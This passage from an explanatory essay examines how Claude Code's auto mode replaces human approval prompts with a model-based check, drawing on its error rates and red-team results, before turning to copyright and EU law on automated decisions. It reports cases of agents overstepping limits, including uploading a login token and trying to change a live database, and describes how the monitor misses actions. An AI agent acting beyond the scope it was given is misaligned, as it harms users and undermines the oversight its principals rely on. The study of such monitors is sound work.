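If both the testers and the check had to approve a command before it could run, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to catch too. The case for keeping a doctor who overrules an AI system was that she might catch its worst mistakes, but these testers caught few of the check's mistakes.

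The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that can run for hours without asking for approval. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a programmer would probably look harder at a command that could delete her own project. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual. The experiment also compared the check with average behaviour, and Anthropic conceded in March that for someone who reviews every action carefully, handing the job to the check is "arguably a regression".

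Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions that used the automated check, 2.4 percent did. But users chose between the two themselves, so they may have used them for different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often harm occurred in the others.

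### A second model in the user's place

In what Anthropic calls auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user before they are taken. Most file reading and most edits inside the project folder skip this review, since they change nothing or are easy to reverse. The model reviews the rest, such as most commands and network requests, and is meant to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the ordinary approval prompts return.

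The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence its decisions. In the version Anthropic described in March, a fast filter that leaned towards blocking flagged actions, and a slower step then reasoned about them. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

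| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

In 10,000 harmless actions, the slower step cut wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40, but the check then missed more than twice as many overreaching actions. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The trade may well be sensible, because a check that keeps stopping harmless work drives people to switch it off. This choice resembles setting the thresholds for asking in Horvitz's LookOut, which users could do themselves. Claude Code's users can add rules about what to block or allow, but Anthropic designs the check and sets the balance between its two steps.

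In most of the misses that Anthropic looked into, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In another case, from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. A command's text often shows whether it is dangerous, but it is harder to work out what the user meant by a few words, which only the user knows.

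Users can state limits during a conversation. If Dana writes that the agent must not publish anything until she has looked at it, the check treats this as a reason to block publishing. But the check finds the limit by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may remove her sentence when it condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed rule that forbids the action.

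### How the check became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Users who had chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

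On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the same three plans. This matters because many people who use those apps aren't programmers. Administrators of large organisations would get an email before the change reached them. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions still start in manual mode if the organisation uses the special configuration for American health data, or if a script starts them without a person present.

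The trade press described the August change more bluntly than Anthropic did, as in Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about instructions that outsiders hide in material an agent reads, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that the check would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it protects against hidden instructions.

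Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test the check in its auto mode. The firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each against every model, and none of the 720 attempts against each of three Anthropic models succeeded in auto mode. But attempts against the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even without the check, so the test is almost no evidence of how much the check adds. Another firm, Apollo Research, used deliberately difficult cases. The check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

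### How much do people delegate?

Users were handing over more of the work before auto mode became the default. Anthropic's February study covered people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from one prompt until it next stops.

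Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting fit this fairly well. In 32 percent of interruptions the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

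The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more skeptically, noting that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interrupting. An interruption rate per turn can also mislead if the turns get longer. In Anthropic's June study, a prompt from a novice at the task led to about 5 actions and a prompt from an expert to about 12. A novice at a task is not the same as a new user of the tool, but if turns lengthened in the same proportion as users gained experience with the tool, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions to about 0.75. Running 750 sessions in five months, about five a day, is also unusually heavy use, and people who work that way may have been readier to delegate from the start.

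The June study covered about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

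People who knew the subject succeeded more often. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and found solid evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15 percent of sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28 to 33 percent. The knowledge that counted was of the task, not necessarily of programming, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. However, the model rated this knowledge from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

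### Has control moved up, or to another machine?

Many users of coding agents no longer decide on individual steps, and those who still do often click "yes" without making a decision. An approval prompt lets users block a step, but it gives them control only if they understand the request and still read it after fifty others.

On a hopeful reading, users now control goals and plans, where they can exercise control better. Dana doesn't care which file the agent changes first, just as Ines doesn't care how the motor turns the lens. Users make most of the planning decisions, reject plans far more readily than commands, and do better when they know the subject. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, and that making people approve every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The tester experiment also makes it hard to defend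 asking for approval at every step.

The less hopeful reading is that control has passed to a second machine. The check determines what Dana has agreed to, and she normally finds out about it only when it blocks something. Anthropic designs the check, can change its rules with an update, and can switch auto mode off remotely. Anthropic also knows how often the check misses actions it should block, while many users probably never look up that figure. This makes it harder to trace an accident to someone who both understood the system and accepted responsibility for it.

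Interrupting an agent is supposed to replace approving its steps, but it depends on the user noticing the right moment. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some users of agents misjudged when they needed to take over. An agent can help by stopping to ask. In February, Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and even more often on complex tasks, and called such stops an important kind of oversight. Auto mode, however, nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. Users may welcome that, but it means the agent asks less when the user is also checking less.

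The 70 and 20 percent figures don't settle whether users are in control, because they count every decision equally, however much the user cares about it. The choice of which database to change counts as execution, but it may be the only decision that mattered to the user that day. Users do reject many plans, but Anthropic planted dangerous commands only in approval prompts, so its experiment can't show whether people would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

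Reviewing the finished result also matters more now. The engineering company Nuro runs agents overnight in auto mode, and its staff review the finished code changes in the morning. According to Anthropic, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25 percent more code changes, all of which people have to review. By default, the check blocks an agent from merging a change that no person has approved, so a human still makes the decision at an important point. But if reviewers come to treat finished changes the way the testers treated prompts, the problem will only have moved to the end of the job.

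All of this assumes that the agent stays within the scope its user has authorised, but Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change a live database, neither of which anyone had intended.

A programmer who was approving 97 percent of prompts without reading them loses very little when the automated check takes over, and probably gains some safety. One who read every command carefully loses a safeguard that may have been better than the check, and should switch back to manual mode for anything she couldn't repair. Most people are somewhere in between and would do best with a few prompts they have chosen themselves. In Claude Code, users can write rules that force a prompt before particular commands, even in auto mode. A user who does this is close to Feng and colleagues' approver, who sets in advance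 which steps need her permission.

Dana could ask to be prompted before anything sends an email, but the rule would look for particular commands and might miss another with the same effect. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. If Dana's agent can't reach her email account, it can still write the reminder program, but it can't send anything to the widower, whatever the check concludes she agreed to.

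## Where does the law draw the line between assistance and automation?

Courts and regulators also have to decide whether someone who clicks "approve" has made a choice. In copyright law, the answer affects who, if anyone, owns a picture made with a machine. In European law on decisions about people, it affects whether a company may let software refuse someone a loan or a job interview.

### The photographer's choices

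In 1882 the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company copied it and sold or offered for sale 85,000 prints. When Sarony sued, the company argued that a photograph has no author because a camera mechanically reproduces whatever is in front of it. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884). Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The Court held that he was the picture's author because it gave visible form to his own idea.

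None of these choices involves the workings of the camera. Ines would pass the same test for her portrait of Tom, because she chose the subject, the framing and the moment while the camera focused. But the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether every photograph has an author. The company had argued that photography involved no originality, and the judges replied that this might be true of ordinary photographs.

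### Why a prompt isn't enough

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the US Copyright Office applied the same reasoning to generative AI. It concluded that a person owns what an AI system produces only to the extent that the person determined its expressive elements, such as the particular words, shapes and colours. Copyright does not protect ideas, and the Office thinks that a prompt mostly conveys ideas.

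To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified fog, soft light and highly detailed wood. The image included the glasses and pipe but not the detailed wood. Gemini supplied the breed, the colouring and the pose, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

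To decide how much control makes someone an author, the U.S. Copyright Office drew on older cases in which one person or group hired another to produce a work. In one, a man had a printer rescale and relabel a collection of maps, and he was the author because he directed the work in such detail that the printer only had to carry it out. In another, a charity commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, but a court held that these were not enough to make the charity an author. The Office therefore asks whether the person or system carrying out the instructions contributes anything beyond "rote or mechanical" work, which current AI systems clearly do.

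In the Copyright Office's view, users don't get copyright by writing more prompts or by picking the best result. It reasons that effort doesn't earn copyright and that each new prompt only produces another chance result. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared picking a result to walking into a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finding one, which doesn't make the visitor a painter.

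### What the user can still own

The U.S. Copyright Office distinguishes assistance from automation by how someone uses a system, not by the type of system, so the same image generator could assist one artist and substitute for another. The Office does not object to AI as an assisting tool. Film studios use it to make actors look younger or to remove a crowd from a scene, and this doesn't weaken their copyright. A novelist can also brainstorm with a chatbot and then write the book herself.

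People can also own parts of a work that AI helped to make, in three ways.

- **Their own material.** The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and had a generator turn it into a realistic picture. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible, but not the realistic lips or the lighting.
- **Selection and arrangement.** For a comic book with AI-generated pictures, the Office protected the text and the way the author had chosen and arranged the pictures, but not the pictures themselves.
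- **Editing.** Some generators let users mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that region. This can give them enough control over individual elements, which the Office judges case by case.

Suppose Dana has software translate her friend's poems and accepts the draft unchanged. Her friend still owns the poems, but on this reasoning Dana would own nothing in the translation. If she reworks the lines, she owns her changes, provided they are creative enough. If she instead wrote the translation herself and took an occasional suggestion from the software, she would have a much stronger claim to the whole translation.

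### Two test cases

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture that he credited to his "Creativity Machine". A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025 because American copyright law requires a human author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but it has little bearing on works that people make with AI because, as Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* explains, Thaler had named the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner.

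Jason Allen's case tests this line. In 2022 he used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art competition at a state fair. He entered at least 624 prompts, each producing four small pictures to choose from, then retouched his choice in Photoshop and enlarged it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that he wouldn't disclose the prompts, comparing it to explaining a magic trick. The Office offered to consider registering his own edits if he gave up any claim to the generated picture, but he wanted to register the whole work and sued.

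Allen argues that his choices shaped the picture, that a camera also produces much of a photograph automatically, and that artists have always been allowed to keep lucky accidents. The U.S. Copyright Office replies that nothing shows that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th. At each step he could only accept or reject an entire picture. Midjourney warned users in its guide that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

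On 25 August 2025, Allen asked the federal court in Colorado for judgment without a trial, as the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* records, and the government filed its own request on 16 January 2026. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* listed no ruling as of June 2026.

A ruling might not settle much about current tools. The Office concedes that the case doesn't concern the models released since early 2025, which let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. Someone who can make a dress red, then lower the sun, then remove a figure, while the rest of the picture stays the same, has much more control than Allen did.

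### Is the line in the wrong place?

Critics of the Office think it underestimates what a detailed prompt can do. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that someone whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception should count as the output's author. A publishers' association compared a user who keeps revising prompts to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it looks right.

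The U.S. Copyright Office draws the line based on a person's control over the work, not on whether they can predict the result. Jackson Pollock couldn't know exactly where his paint would land, but he chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his body. A wildlife photographer who leaves a camera in a forest doesn't know when an animal will walk past, but she chose the angle and the exposure.

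The comparison with photography is still awkward for the Office, because a tourist who photographs a church with a phone makes far fewer choices than Allen did in 624 attempts. Part of the answer is that the tourist's copyright doesn't cover everything in the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church, in which the court held that copyright covered only what the photographer had contributed, not the pose, the clothes or the church. The Office offered Allen similar terms, so the two treatments are more consistent than they look. Still, framing a picture counts as a contribution and describing one usually doesn't. That difference seems right when the same description produces a dozen different pictures, but it gets harder to defend as the tools follow descriptions more closely.

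The Office allows that prompts could be enough if AI systems gave users so much control that the machine's part became mechanical. It also says users' control could decrease, because they have less of it when systems rewrite their prompts before acting on them.

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court drew the line differently from the U.S. Copyright Office. The case concerned a picture that a man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion and that someone else had used without permission. The court agreed that copyright requires a human author, but it decided that the user was the author. He had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments, and the court considered the picture his intellectual achievement and a personal expression. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts. The court and the Office both require a human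 author but reach opposite results, because the court gave weight to the choices the user made while producing the picture, whereas the Office looks for the user's control over what is in it.

### Decisions about people

An automated system that wrongly refuses a loan harms an applicant who never chose to use it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and hiring without any human intervention.

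There are three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human step in, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore often allows full automation, as long as a person can review the decision afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

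Under the EU data protection authorities' joint guidelines of 2018, a company cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

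### When somebody else follows the score

In the SCHUFA case, one company ran the software and another made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay their debts and sells this score to banks. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

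The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the bank couldn't give it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Knowledge and responsibility were similarly divided in the case of the weapon, which its programmers understood and its commanders answered for, but here both companies benefited from the division.

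The ruling did not ban credit scores. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, and the Court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law provided one. The Court also did not define "draws strongly". As with the programmers who approved 97 percent of commands, a high rate of agreement doesn't show how much a person relies on the tool, because banks may follow a score that is usually right and still think about each case.

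One could test whether a bank weighs other evidence by looking at cases where that evidence contradicts the score. Suppose 200 people with low scores apply for a loan, and 40 of them prove that their score is based on a debt they have repaid. If the bank accepts 20 of those 40 and refuses everyone else, it is weighing evidence, even though it follows the score 90 percent of the time. If it accepts only 2 of the 40 and no one else, it probably isn't, even if an employee signs each letter.

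The recruiter who sees five of five hundred applications does worse on this test, because no human has looked at the other 495. Those rejections are fully automated, and under the SCHUFA ruling the firm that ranks the applicants for her may also be making a decision.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice expanded what people can find out about automated decisions. An Austrian woman could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. We applied the same test to Dana's email program, but here the person affected by the decision has the right to ask for the explanation.

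### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Makers can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

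Herbert, the executive whose accredited hiring software was biased against Black women, shows what this would mean. The Act lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What Article 14 asks | What it would mean for Herbert |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | He knows which groups of applicants the maker tested it on, and can see whom it rejects. |
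| Remain aware of automation bias | Training or the screen reminds him that he may agree too readily. |
| Interpret the output correctly | He knows what a score of 30 stands for. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can invite April despite her score. |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | He can halt the sorting if it goes wrong. |

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

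The list covers much of what a level of automation leaves out, such as understanding, overriding and stopping, but it doesn't guarantee Herbert a minimum time per application. A manager who expects three hundred decisions a day could make every other power on the list useless. Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, which ought to include time.

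The clause on automation bias requires only awareness. The testers who let dangerous commands through might well have agreed that people tend to click "yes" too easily. A stronger rule would require the organisation to measure how many of the system's mistakes its overseers catch, for example by planting some. Even an attentive overseer would struggle to spot a bias like the one in Herbert's software, which shows up across hundreds of applicants but seldom in a single file. The Act leaves most of that problem to its separate rules on training data.

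Article 6 of the Act is also a direct attempt to separate assistance from automation. A system in one of the listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has finished. Software that files applications by date could qualify. The exemption never covers software that profiles people, so it excludes the usual kind of applicant ranking.

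These duties aren't in force yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including Herbert's, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. Until the duties start, April would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

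### Does signing off count as control?

| Law | Is it enough to sign off? | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | No, however carefully the person chooses | Nobody owns the generated part. |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, unless the person can change the decision and really considers it | The automated decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer must be able to refuse, but the article doesn't test whether they ever do | Authorities can act against a maker whose design prevents oversight. |

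All three reject oversight by a person who has no choice but to approve the system's output, but they differ about a person who could refuse and doesn't. An employee who can override a score but never opens a file could be working with a system that meets Article 14 of the AI Act, while her employer might still be breaking the GDPR. This is because Article 14 is a rule for designers, who can give an overseer the means to disagree but can't make her read the files.

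The laws also differ on whether careful review is enough. Allen's prompts produced about 2,500 small pictures and he rejected nearly all of them, which is far more attention than most approval requests get. The U.S. Copyright Office still does not consider this authorship, because someone who delegates the creation and approves the result leaves the expression to someone or something else. If Herbert rejected software recommendations with the same care, he would probably satisfy Article 22, even if he wrote none of the assessment.

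That difference is reasonable because the laws have different purposes. Copyright rewards people for what they create, and a veto creates nothing. Article 22 protects April from a machine's mistake, and a person with a veto can provide that protection if they read her application and are free to invite her.
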